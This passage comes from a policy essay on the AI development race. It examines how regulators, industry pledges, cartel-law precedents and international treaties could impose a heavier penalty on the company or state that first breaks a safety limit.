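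The argument is strong if the rivals would race whatever Anthropic did, because holding back might then make nobody safer, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues. It is much weaker if the rivals are racing partly because Anthropic is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. He says that candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. That may work for practices that are easy to copy, but recruitment may not be enough to persuade a rival to delay a product for six months, which is a much larger sacrifice.

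Any company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can use the same defence. If two of them do, each will continue because of the other. According to CTV News, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, considered the company's safety efforts genuine but said it was locked in a race because it believed "no one else will act responsibly". Coxon thinks no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

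The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summed up Anthropic's excuse for releasing potentially unsafe models as "they started it". That summary is too generous in one respect, because the excuse applies even if nobody started anything (see the appendix). His main objection is that Anthropic damaged trust by breaking earlier promises people had relied on, which made it harder for AI companies to coordinate with each other and with governments. He did credit Anthropic with announcing the change in advance.

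An announced exception to a safety policy is better than a secret one because competitors can predict what will trigger it. But if a company revises a firm promise under competitive pressure, others will be less likely to believe its next one. This does the most damage in an assurance game, where each company is willing to hold back only if it expects the others to do the same.

### Calls to slow down together

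Companies that don't want to slow down alone could agree to slow down together, and several people in the industry proposed this in 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in June Anthropic offered to help build the systems needed for a credible slowdown or pause. According to an opinion piece by Samaa TV, these would let developers check that others around the world had slowed down and that nobody was using the pause to race ahead in secret. Scientific American reported doubts about the timing, because Anthropic had just filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and quoted a prediction that Elon Musk "would never slow down".

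In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The letter, quoted by Reece (2026), argues that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. Employers probably found an option to slow down easier to endorse than a promise to do so.

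Amodei's September essay went further by proposing that companies slow down. The proposal had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would work together to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk also supported the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Companies would then still race internally, where the detection lag is longest. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,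 also expressed support. But President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

The second essay, published in November, outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automated AI development, and pacing of the most advanced models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes the speed limit as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a new model can help build its successors. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, with an exemption for safety work. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

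The delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can sometimes slow down without losing much to find out whether its rival will slow down too, and this delay could serve as such a test. The early signs are not encouraging. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although it had presumably been working on them long before the delay began.

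None of Amodei's three steps or five principles, as he lists them, is a heavier penalty for the first company to break ranks. In his September essay, he calls for regulating all the leading American companies because that would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That rule would apply equally to every company it covers. His November essay comes closer to unequal treatment. He argues there that companies should be liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, and that responsibility "should be apportioned based on fault", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A court could treat starting a race as a greater fault than joining one, but it would act only after someone had suffered harm.

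Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts that the rules on risk reports and tests would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. Mowshowitz also says that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This lack of access seriously weakens any rule about who moved first, because embedded evaluators are best placed to notice a secret breach.

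Other critics object to who would benefit. The American Conservative argues that costly rules would protect large incumbents from new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning it, and questions whether the industry should police itself. A limit on speed tends to preserve the companies' ranking when it takes effect. This is a good reason not to let the leader write the limit or decide who has broken it, though it doesn't make the limit itself wrong.

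### Conditional pledges and coordinated pauses

A conditional pledge is a promise to hold off deploying if enough others do too. This is better than waiting to see what others do because all the pledges can take effect at the same time.

| Company | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of other companies that must hold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All five companies can hold, because each then has four others holding with it. Suppose A, too, will hold only if at least one other company does. If each waits for the rest to commit first, none will commit. If they sign conditional pledges that take effect at the same time, every condition is met and all five hold.

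One defection can also make these pledges fail one after another. If E stops holding back, each of the other four still has three others holding back, which is enough for all of them. But if A stops, E no longer has the four others it needs, so it stops too. That leaves D with only two, so D stops, followed by C and B. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions resembles E's pledge, because it applies only if every relevant competitor is careful.

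To prevent the collapse, each company could agree to tolerate one departure. If every company in the table that needs others to stay at the safe pace required one fewer, A could leave and the remaining four would still stay. But each company would then want to be the one that leaves. A penalty on the first to leave would make leaving first less attractive, so the others could stay at the safe pace instead of racing in response. This would spare bystanders the danger that more racers would create.

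The signatories could impose a modest penalty themselves, for example by no longer sharing their safety research with the company that left. If that were too small to deter a company pursuing a large prize, they would need help from regulators, courts or suppliers.

Under a related scheme called coordinated pausing, companies agree in advance that if one of them finds a dangerous capability in a model, it will stop the relevant work and tell the others. The others will then stop similar work until suitable precautions are ready. The discovery of a danger therefore gives companies a reason to stop, whereas a competitor clause gives them a reason to relax their safety policies after a rival's dangerous release.

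The company that discovers the danger may well be the leader, but penalising it would be a mistake because that would give it a reason to keep quiet or to avoid looking for dangers at all. Its rivals must also stop, so it can report the problem without losing its place in the race. The heavier penalty should fall on the first company that carries on after the warning or resumes work before the agreed precautions are ready. That company is easier to identify than the initiator of an ordinary race, since everyone knows when the pause began.

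A pause of this kind needs someone other than the competitors to confirm the danger and decide when it has passed. Otherwise a company that had fallen behind could exaggerate a finding to stop the leader's next release, and a company that was ready to deploy could declare the danger over too soon. The waiting period Amodei proposes would avoid the problem of exaggerated findings because it would apply automatically to every new frontier model. But 60 or 90 days may be far too long for a harmless model and too short for a dangerous one, so the power to extend the period matters.

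## Enforcing an unequal penalty on companies

Competition authorities already fine a company more for starting an offence than for joining one. In a cartel, competing companies secretly fix prices or share out customers, and the European Union can increase the fine for the company that instigated the agreement. To do the same in a race to deploy AI, an authority would need a published limit, a way to detect breaches, a way to decide who was first, a penalty it could collect, and a rule for when a company stops counting as the initiator. Authorities have experience with most of these from cartel cases.

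### The surcharge for starting a cartel

The law firm Skadden (2015) explains how the European Commission calculates fines under its 2006 guidelines. The Commission takes up to 30% of a company's sales in the affected market and multiplies it by the number of years the offence lasted. For a cartel, it adds another 15 to 25% of those sales. It may then increase the total for aggravating circumstances, which include repeat offences, obstructing the investigation, and being the leader or instigator. A European Commission factsheet (2011) also lists "ring leader" as an aggravating factor.

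A company with €100 million of relevant sales might be fined 20% of that for each of three years, plus another 20%, for a total of €80 million. In two of the best-known cases, the Commission increased fines by 35% and 50% for instigating or leading. At 35%, the instigator in this example would pay €108 million and the others €80 million.

That is a much smaller difference than in most of the earlier examples, where the responder paid nothing. In the example of two companies whose starts are visible, the rival responds if its fine is below 1, and the prospect of a response deters the initiator if the initiator's fine is above 1. With a 35% surcharge, both conditions hold only if the basic fine is between 0.74 and 1. A basic fine between 1 and 2.22 deters the rival from responding but doesn't deter the initiator from starting. Above 2.22, the initiator's fine deters it even from racing alone.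 A regulator would need to know the companies' payoffs very well to set a fine in the lower range. If the responder paid no more than a third of the initiator's fine, any initiator's fine above 1 would work. Cartel law is therefore a good precedent for penalising the initiator more heavily, but its usual surcharge would probably be too small for a race.

### Proving who had the idea

In November 2001 the Commission fined the German chemical company BASF €296.16 million for its part in eight vitamin cartels. The judgment in BASF's appeal, case T-15/02, defines an instigator as a company that persuaded or encouraged others to set up a cartel or join one. If two companies create a cartel together, only the one that took the initiative is an instigator. A leader is a significant driving force in running the cartel once it exists.

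The Court of First Instance's *The CFI reduces the fines imposed on BASF to 236.845 million euros* (2006) reports that the court cancelled 35% increases in four of BASF's eight fines. For vitamin C, the Commission had not produced enough evidence that BASF was a leader or instigator. For the other three products, it had not explained whether the increase was for instigating, leading, or both.

Once BASF no longer counted as an instigator or leader, it also became eligible for more leniency. Its fine for the beta-carotene cartel fell from €43.2 million to €16 million. Cancelling the surcharge accounts for only €11.2 million of that reduction. The other €16 million came from the discount for cooperation, which the court raised from 50% to 75% because BASF had also been the first to provide decisive evidence.

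The Dutch bitumen cartel was a harder case. According to KHL's *Dutch cartel fined US$ 336 million* (2008), the Commission increased the fines of Shell and the road builder Volker Wessels Stevin by 50% each for founding the cartel, and added another 50% to Shell's for a repeat offence. Van Bael & Bellis' *EU General Court Reduces Fines In Dutch Bitumen Cartel Appeal* (2012) explains that the evidence showed Shell had proposed a special rebate for the road builders, but not whether this was Shell's own idea or a request from Volker Wessels Stevin. Shell had also spoken for the other suppliers at meetings. On appeal, the court accepted that Shell played a particular role at the beginning, but not that it led the cartel later. It cut Shell's fine from €108 million to €81 million.

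The cartel lasted from 1994 to 2002, and the court ruled in 2012. By then, 18 years after the cartel began, an authority with the power to search offices and demand documents had failed to prove which of two founders had taken the initiative. In another case, the court cancelled a 50% increase in a tobacco buyer's fine. The buyer had attended at most four of the cartel's nearly 30 meetings over more than five years, and nothing in the file showed that it had brought any other company into the cartel.

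These cases count against defining the initiator of a race as the party that drew others in, because cartel instigators are defined in roughly the same way. They are less of a problem for the definition adopted earlier, which depends on whether a company breached a published limit, but a regulator would still have to prove what each company knew about its rivals.

An accused company must also have a chance to answer. The court in the tobacco case held that the Commission must disclose its factual basis for calling a company the leader when it brings formal charges, because that label can greatly increase the fine. An AI regulator that gave companies the same right could not name the initiator within days. It could act faster by first ordering every company above the limit to return below it, and later deciding who started the race.

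### Excluding the ringleader from leniency

Cartel members know more about the cartel than any investigator does, so authorities offer leniency to members that report it. In *7-3.000*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, the US Department of Justice promises not to bring criminal charges against a company that qualifies. The company must report promptly after discovering the offence, cooperate fully and try to compensate those it harmed. It must not have coerced anyone into joining, and it must show that it "clearly was not the leader or originator of that activity". If an investigation is already under way, only the first company to qualify can receive leniency. A company that is still gathering evidence can reserve its place in the queue with a "marker".

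The European Commission's first leniency policy, which applied to BASF, also barred instigators from the largest reductions. Since 2002, the Commission has denied full immunity only to companies that coerced others.

Excluding the ringleader seems fair and might discourage companies from becoming one, but it can also make an existing cartel more stable, a possibility economists have studied. (Herre, Mimra and Rasch, and Bos and Wandschneider, have both written on excluding ringleaders.) An example with invented numbers shows how this might happen. Two companies are in a cartel, and each would get 0 by leaving it and paying no fine. If neither reports the cartel, each expects to get 1. If only one reports, it gets 0 and the other loses 10. If both report, each is equally likely to be first, so each loses 5 on average.

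A company then does better by staying silent only if it thinks there is less than a one in six chance that the other will report. Above that, each reports because it fears the other will. If the ringleader cannot get leniency, it would lose 10 by reporting, so it will stay silent whatever it expects the other company to do. The other company knows this and no longer fears being reported. It stays silent too, because silence is worth 1 and reporting is worth 0.

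The exclusion could still discourage cartels in two ways. A company that expects to be blamed may not want to organise one, and a ringleader that remains exposed to penalties may demand a larger share of the profits, which the other members may refuse. Which effect is larger probably varies by industry.

Competitors in a race, by contrast, are not protecting a shared secret, and a responder has good reason to report the initiator even without leniency. The exclusion would remove the initiator's own reason to confess. If a company that secretly exceeded the limit will face the full penalty whether or not it confesses, it will probably keep going. A better rule would reduce its penalty if it reported itself before anyone else had responded, stopped the work and gave up any lead it had gained. If it could keep the lead, a company would have an incentive to break the limit, profit for a few months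 and then confess.

### Matching a competitor's price

American law is also lenient in some cases to companies responding to a rival. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricts price discrimination, or charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods. A seller accused of this can defend itself by proving that it lowered its price in good faith to meet a competitor's equally low price. This defence removes liability entirely rather than just reducing the penalty.

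The defence has limits that would suit a rule about racing. A seller may match a rival's price but may not knowingly undercut it. Under the same principle, if one company cut its safety testing from 90 days to 40, a competitor could respond by cutting its own to 40 days but not to 30. The seller also needs reasonable grounds to believe that the lower price exists. In 1945 the Supreme Court refused the defence to a glucose manufacturer that had accepted reports of its rivals' offers without checking them.

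A company could check by asking its rival, but that can be illegal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a case in which gypsum board manufacturers had telephoned each other to verify prices, saying they did so to comply with the Robinson-Patman Act. It held that this purpose did not exempt them from the law against price fixing, and that a seller acting in good faith doesn't need to be certain of a rival's price. AI companies that contacted each other to confirm a breach might run into the same problem, so a regulator should tell them whether one has occurred.

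The analogy fails on the most important point, however, because a second price cut benefits more buyers, whereas a second company that cuts its testing adds to the danger, at least if the risks are separate. The price defence is therefore a better argument for capping how far a responder may go than for excusing the responder altogether.

### Detecting a breach

Both the initiator's penalty and its rivals' response depend on someone discovering the breach in time. In the earlier two-company example, raising the rival's chance of discovering it in time from 50% to 90% would reduce the penalty needed for deterrence from 2 units to 1.2. If one unit is worth $10 billion, the better detection would deter a start as effectively as adding $8 billion to the penalty.

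An evaluator embedded in an AI company can discover a breach before the company deploys anything, but knows only when that company acted. To decide who was first, the regulator has to compare dates from both companies, so it needs evaluators in each who use the same definitions. The evaluators should also be able to report a breach directly to the regulator without the company's permission.

Companies could help establish the dates by depositing a fingerprint of their training and testing logs with the regulator every day. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but it reveals nothing about the contents. In a later dispute, the company would have to produce the logs, and the regulator could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had altered them. The fingerprints would not expose experiments the company never logged, which is one reason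 to keep an evaluator on the premises.

Employees may report what evaluators miss. Suppose 20 people know about a secret project, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one does so is 64%. If better legal protection raised each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 88%. If 100 people knew, a report would be almost certain even at 5% each. Real employees are not independent, because they share managers, friends and stock options, so these figures are probably too high. Even so, large projects will probably be hard to hide, and a company trying to hide one would probably restrict it to a few people, which would slow the project down.

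California's frontier AI law, which covers developers of the most advanced models, protects certain employees who report serious dangers. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. That channel helps with careless breaches, but not with one the chief executive ordered. In that case, an employee needs an outside body to report to and a legal right to give it confidential dates and test results.

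### Accusations by rivals

Rivals are another source of information, but an unreliable one. Suppose that suspending a company's product for a month is worth $500 million to its main competitor. An accusation with only a 5% chance of leading to a suspension is then worth $25 million on average, enough to cover large legal fees. If the accused company can make accusations in return, the regulator will spend much of its time on complaints.

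The regulator could reduce this incentive by penalising accusations that a company knew to be false. It should not penalise honest mistakes, since rivals may be the first to see signs of a real breach, such as a sudden improvement in a product. It could also wait for its own evidence before suspending anything, so that an accuser would gain nothing from a claim that the first inspection disproved.

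When the regulator finds that one company started a race, it also gives that company's competitors permission to respond. The regulator might publish a dated notice when it confirms a breach, and accept as responders only companies that exceeded the limit after that date. This would settle most arguments about what each company knew, but it would also tell all the competitors at once that they may race under a lighter penalty. To avoid setting off a race this way, the regulator could first give the initiator perhaps two weeks to return below the limit, and publish the notice only if the initiator failed to.

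A company that found convincing evidence on its own would then have to wait for the notice. That is reasonable if the regulator usually takes weeks, but not if it takes a year. A delay that long would leave careful companies unprotected and weaken the threat of a response that makes a small penalty sufficient.

### Fines under current AI laws

Existing AI laws give regulators much weaker powers than competition law does. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models, which include large language models, up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence and any commitments the company has made. California can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation on a large developer, including for failing to follow its published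 safety framework. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The penalty provisions of these three laws do not distinguish between a company that breaks a rule first and one that breaks it in response. New York's larger fine is for a company's repeat violations, so the first company in the industry to break a rule would face the smaller fine if it had never broken one before. The Commission might be able to treat starting a race as adding to the gravity of a violation, as it does with instigating a cartel, but the AI Act does not mention this. In California, whether a company can be penalised depends largely on what it promised, since a framework with a competitor clause could excuse a response that a stricter framework would forbid.

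For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' sales.

| How the company benefits from starting first | Gain that would outweigh a certain fine of $1.5 billion | Gain if the regulator catches it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| A three-month lead with no lasting effect | $500 million of extra profit a month (12% of turnover) | $250 million a month (6%) |
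| A six-month lead with no lasting effect | $250 million a month (6%) | $125 million a month (3%) |
| Customers who stay permanently, with future profits discounted by 20% a year | $300 million a year (0.6%) | $150 million a year (0.3%) |

If a lead of a few months brings only temporary sales, the fine could deter some companies. To cover it, a company would need to make an extra profit of 12% of turnover from being three months early, which is a lot. But if the lead wins customers who stay, a permanent gain of less than 1% of turnover is enough to outweigh the fine. Investors may care even more about the long term. If they value the company at $1 trillion, the fine is 0.15% of that, and news of a successful release could easily change the share price by more.

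In the earlier example, the initiator still gained one unit after its rival responded. If a unit is $10 billion, a fine imposed only on the initiator would have to exceed 20% of this company's $50 billion turnover to deter it from starting the race. European competition law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, which would be $5 billion. Even the more established system therefore could not deter the company with a fine alone.

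The AI Act's formula is weaker against the companies most likely to start a race. It uses the previous year's turnover, so a company whose sales have since tripled would pay at most 1% of its current turnover. A research company that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would pay at most €15 million. A limit based on a company's spending on computing power, or on its market value, would keep up better with its growth. Neither measure is perfect, since market value can change quickly and companies can rent computers through partners.

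### Other penalties

A fine is not the only way to make the initiator pay more. The amounts in this table are illustrative.

| Penalty | Initiator | Responder | When the company bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 10% of turnover | 2% of turnover | After the investigation and any appeals |
| Liability for harm | Damages plus an additional sum | Damages | After someone has suffered harm |
| Forfeited profits | Twice the profit from releasing early | The profit from releasing early | After someone has calculated the profit |
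| Posted bond | The whole bond | A quarter of the bond | Before the race, with the money returned if the company holds |
| Suspended deployment | Until the product passes its tests, plus an extra period | Until the product passes its tests | As soon as the order takes effect |

Under **liability**, a court does not need to know in advance which precautions are worthwhile, because a company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to find out. This works only if the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $2 billion would halve that chance. The precaution would save the public $5 billion on average. But the company can lose no more than $100 billion, so the precaution would reduce its expected payments by only $500 million, and the company will not take it. A surcharge for the initiator would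 make no difference, because ordinary damages would already exceed everything the company owns. Compulsory insurance could extend the company's liability, but only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover.

With **forfeited profits**, the regulator does not have to guess how large a deterrent must be, because the penalty grows with the gain. But if it catches only half of all initiators, it has to take twice the profit from those it catches. It must also work out how much of the profit came from releasing early. That may be possible when the early release added three months of sales, but it would be close to impossible when the release attracted the engineers who built the next model.

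**A bond** makes collection easier, because the company hands over the money before anyone knows whether it will race. The government is probably the safest recipient of a forfeited bond, although there is a case for compensating competitors that held back and lost business through no fault of their own. In the two-company example, a bond of 2 that goes to the government deters A, because B would respond and A would end up with 2 instead of 3. If the same bond went to B on condition that B held, B would get 2 by holding and 1 by responding. B would therefore hold, and A would race alone for 6 − 2 = 4. Paying B whether or not it responded would preserve the threat of a response, but any bond above 2 would give B a reason to provoke A, because B would be better off if A started a race than if both held.

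**Suspending deployment** is the only one of the five that can directly reduce the danger from a product already on the market. The extra period for the initiator could reflect the time it gained. If a company released a product three months early and had an even chance of getting away with it, a six-month suspension would cancel its average gain. This assumes that every month of sales is worth the same, but the first months of a new product are probably worth more. A suspension also punishes customers who depend on the product, and it doesn't stop the company from using the product internally. A company that used its suspended model to build the next one might hardly be behind when the order ended, so the order also has to cover development if the advantage lies there.

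A combination would probably work best. A regulator could suspend the product immediately, take a bond large enough to make small breaches unprofitable, and leave fines and damages to be settled later.

### Collecting the penalty and ending it

A company can postpone a fine by appealing. The vitamin fines took more than four years to get through their first appeal, and Shell's took six. If a company discounts future money by 20% a year, paying a $1.5 billion fine after five years is equivalent to paying about $600 million today. The European Commission can require a bank guarantee while an appeal is pending, which protects the money if the company fails. The guarantee does less to offset what the company gains from the delay, unless the company also pays interest that reflects what its money earns in the meantime.

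The company that starts a race may also win it. By the time an appeal ends, hospitals, banks and the regulator's government might depend on its products, and the government may hesitate to damage the company. This is an argument for bonds and early suspensions, which take effect before the company becomes indispensable.

An initiator should be able to lose that status by withdrawing, as an aggressor can in the law of self-defence. Under competition law, instigating a cartel increases the fine for that cartel, and a repeat offence increases the fine for a later one, but the company doesn't remain an instigator in between. An AI company could lose the status once an inspector confirmed that it was back below the limit and no longer had a head start. If it had gained three months, it might have to pause for three months, or until its competitors caught up by safe means.

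The leniency for responders also has to expire. They might have 30 days to return below the limit after the regulator announced that the initiator had stopped. Any company still above the limit after those 30 days would count as the initiator of a new race.

### Challengers and incumbents

Fudenberg and Koh also mention the worry that rules to slow AI would protect incumbents. This worry is more serious if the penalty depends on being first. A challenger usually has to do something new to attract customers, whereas an incumbent can wait, and a regulator trying to identify who started the race will look at whoever has just changed the market.

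The size of the penalty can also favour incumbents. Under the AI Act limit of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, a startup with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of its turnover. That is five times the maximum rate for a company with a turnover above €500 million. A startup also has fewer lawyers to dispute the order of events, and a suspension of a few months could bankrupt it, while an incumbent with other products would survive.

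Small companies are not necessarily less dangerous, and exempting them from the penalty would encourage large companies to move their riskiest work into small ones. Regulators would protect small companies better by basing the limit on how dangerous the system is and how well it has been tested. A challenger could then release a new product first without penalty if it had tested the product properly. Regulators could also pay for part of the testing for small companies.

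Incumbents might support such a penalty for honest reasons. In UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita says that companies may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company that wants to exclude challengers and one that wants to test more without falling behind may ask for the same law, but the details each asks for are better evidence of its motive. A company mainly concerned about pressure from its rivals should be willing to accept limits on its own next model, and an initiator test that could go against it.

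### What companies can enforce among themselves

AI companies could in principle do without a regulator by agreeing on a limit and punishing whoever broke it first. They might refuse to share research with that company, or ask their suppliers of chips and computing power to stop serving it. Competition law makes this risky. The EU treaty prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment", and a promise by rivals to develop AI more slowly could fit that description. The treaty allows exceptions for agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but the companies would have to prove that theirs qualified.

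American courts have been sceptical of similar arguments about safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional association's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, which the association had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court replied that competitors cannot legally defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. In 1941 it had ruled against dress designers who jointly boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs, although they saw themselves as preventing a wrong. A group of AI companies that cut off an initiator would resemble the dress designers, and the initiator would probably be the first to sue.

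These precedents leave room for some cooperation. A company can usually decide on its own to test for longer, or to stop doing business with a rival it considers dangerous. Competitors can jointly ask a legislature for a limit, and they can obey one that the law imposes. They can probably also agree on technical testing methods, as long as the agreement doesn't decide when each may release a product. Amodei's proposal that companies coordinate their pace goes further, and would be legally safer if a law authorised it.

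Such a law could exempt an agreement from antitrust rules if a public agency approved the limit and took part in the meetings. The exemption should cover only the safety agreement, because companies that meet to discuss release dates could easily start discussing prices. The agency should also decide which company was first. If the companies decided by vote, four of five could name the fifth as the initiator and divide its customers among themselves.

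## Enforcing an unequal penalty on states

No institution can decide which state broke a limit first and then collect a fine from it, as an agency can with a company. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. A state that starts a race will therefore be penalised only if its rivals, or a coalition, are willing to impose the penalty and accept some harm to themselves.

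Suppose a state would gain $10 billion by starting a race, even after its rival responded. Five other states could each cut off trade with it, which would cost the initiator $3 billion and the state cutting off trade $1 billion. If all five take part, the initiator faces a loss of $15 billion and holds back. Four would still be enough to deter it, so each state has a reason to stay out and avoid losing $1 billion. If two stay out, the loss falls to $9 billion and the race goes ahead. A powerful initiator can also retaliate against the coalition, so the penalty depends on the initiator's power as well as its actions.

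International law already excuses some states that respond to another's breach. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), one state's serious breach entitles every other party to suspend its own compliance if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The rule's drafters had disarmament treaties in mind. Like the competitor clauses in company safety policies, the rule is lenient towards those who respond but does not impose a heavier penalty on whoever moves first.

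### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and many others joined with a reservation that let them use these weapons against any enemy that broke the ban. Between these states, the Protocol therefore barred only first use. A victim could retaliate with such weapons if it had a stock of them.

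The threat of retaliation, along with other factors such as the difficulty of using gas in a fast-moving campaign, probably helped to keep gas off the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, when both sides held large stocks. Restraint failed against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, claiming to be retaliating for Ethiopian atrocities. Japan, which had not ratified the Protocol, used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s.

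The race to build stocks of chemical weapons continued during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each accumulated tens of thousands of tonnes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, storing and using chemical weapons under any circumstances, and allows no reservations. A member attacked with gas may not retaliate with gas, but it can ask other members for protective equipment and other help. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared.

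Punishment for breaking the Convention has been weaker. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions in 2017, and the Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights only in 2021.

The right to reply in kind to a gas attack limited the use of gas but gave every state a reason to prepare to use it. A similar right in an AI treaty would give each state a reason to keep an unsafe system ready for release. States could give up the right for gas because gas had become less useful to the great powers and because inspectors can visit chemical plants, but neither condition currently holds for advanced AI.

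### Battleships and export loans

The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and for ten years these navies started almost no new ones. Competition shifted to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the American, British and Japanese cruiser fleets and included an "escalator clause". If shipbuilding by any other country threatened one of the three, the threatened country could exceed its limit after telling the other two by how much and why. The other two could then increase their fleets in proportion.

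Japan left the system at the end of 1936. A third treaty, between Britain, France and the United States, kept battleships to 35,000 tons and again allowed them to exceed the limit if a country outside the treaty did. Early in 1938 the three asked Japan to confirm that it was not building anything larger. Japan refused to say, so they invoked the clause and raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had started building the Yamato, a ship of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937. The US Navy began the Iowa, the first ship to use the new limit, more than two and a half years later.

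The fixed limits slowed the race in battleships, but the escalator clause did not restrain Japan, which had already decided to build and had a long head start. Two features of the clause are still worth copying. The responders moved to a higher limit instead of abandoning limits, and they acted on Japan's refusal to answer without waiting for proof. Acting on a refusal would suit secret AI projects, although a state may refuse an inspection to protect other secrets.

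Governments also compete by offering foreign buyers cheap loans to buy their exporters' goods. In 1978, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods for these loans. A member may match another government's more generous terms if it notifies the other members. A subsidised loan wins few orders when every other government can match it, and subsidies among the members fell over the next two decades. Lower market interest rates also helped by making the agreed minimum easier to follow. But China never joined and became the largest lender of this kind, and in 2023 the members relaxed their own limits on repayment periods.

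Canada tried the matching defence in a dispute with Brazil over regional jets. In 2000 the World Trade Organization (WTO) authorised Canada to retaliate against Brazil's subsidised loans by up to C$344 million a year. The next year Canada lent cheaply to an airline buying Canadian jets and said it was only matching Brazil's offer. A WTO panel rejected that defence. The WTO then authorised Brazil to retaliate by up to $248 million, which included a 20% addition because Canada had said it would keep the loan in place. The addition penalised Canada for persisting with a subsidy rather than for starting the race. In both cases the WTO could only permit the injured state to retaliate.

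### Nuclear tests from 1958 to 1998

In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, though no treaty required them to. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. The Soviet government had promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

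On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later, so it must have been preparing for months. That autumn it carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed testing within two weeks, but only underground, where tests spread little fallout. It waited until April 1962 to resume testing in the atmosphere. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. In 1963 the three original parties banned tests in the atmosphere, though they continued testing underground.

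The expected American response did not deter the Soviet Union, and for a year the race was faster than ever. Even who had started it was open to argument, because the Soviet promise depended on what "the Western powers" did, and France belonged to their alliance. The same problem arose over whether Microsoft and OpenAI were one party or two.

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan did so on 28 and 30 May. American law required the same sanctions against both. The United States cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit, barred its banks from lending to either government, and opposed loans from international lenders. Before Pakistan's tests, President Clinton had offered it aid and aircraft if it held back, but he could not promise to exempt it from sanctions if it tested only in response to India.

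The same sanctions hurt Pakistan, the responder, much more than India. India had foreign reserves of over $25 billion and soon raised about $4 billion more by selling bonds to Indians abroad. Pakistan had little more than $1 billion in reserves and depended on loans from the International Monetary Fund. It froze foreign-currency bank accounts and came close to default. The sanctions also didn't last. Congress exempted food credits within two months, partly because American farmers sold wheat to Pakistan, and President Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when he wanted both countries' help after the attacks on New York and Washington.

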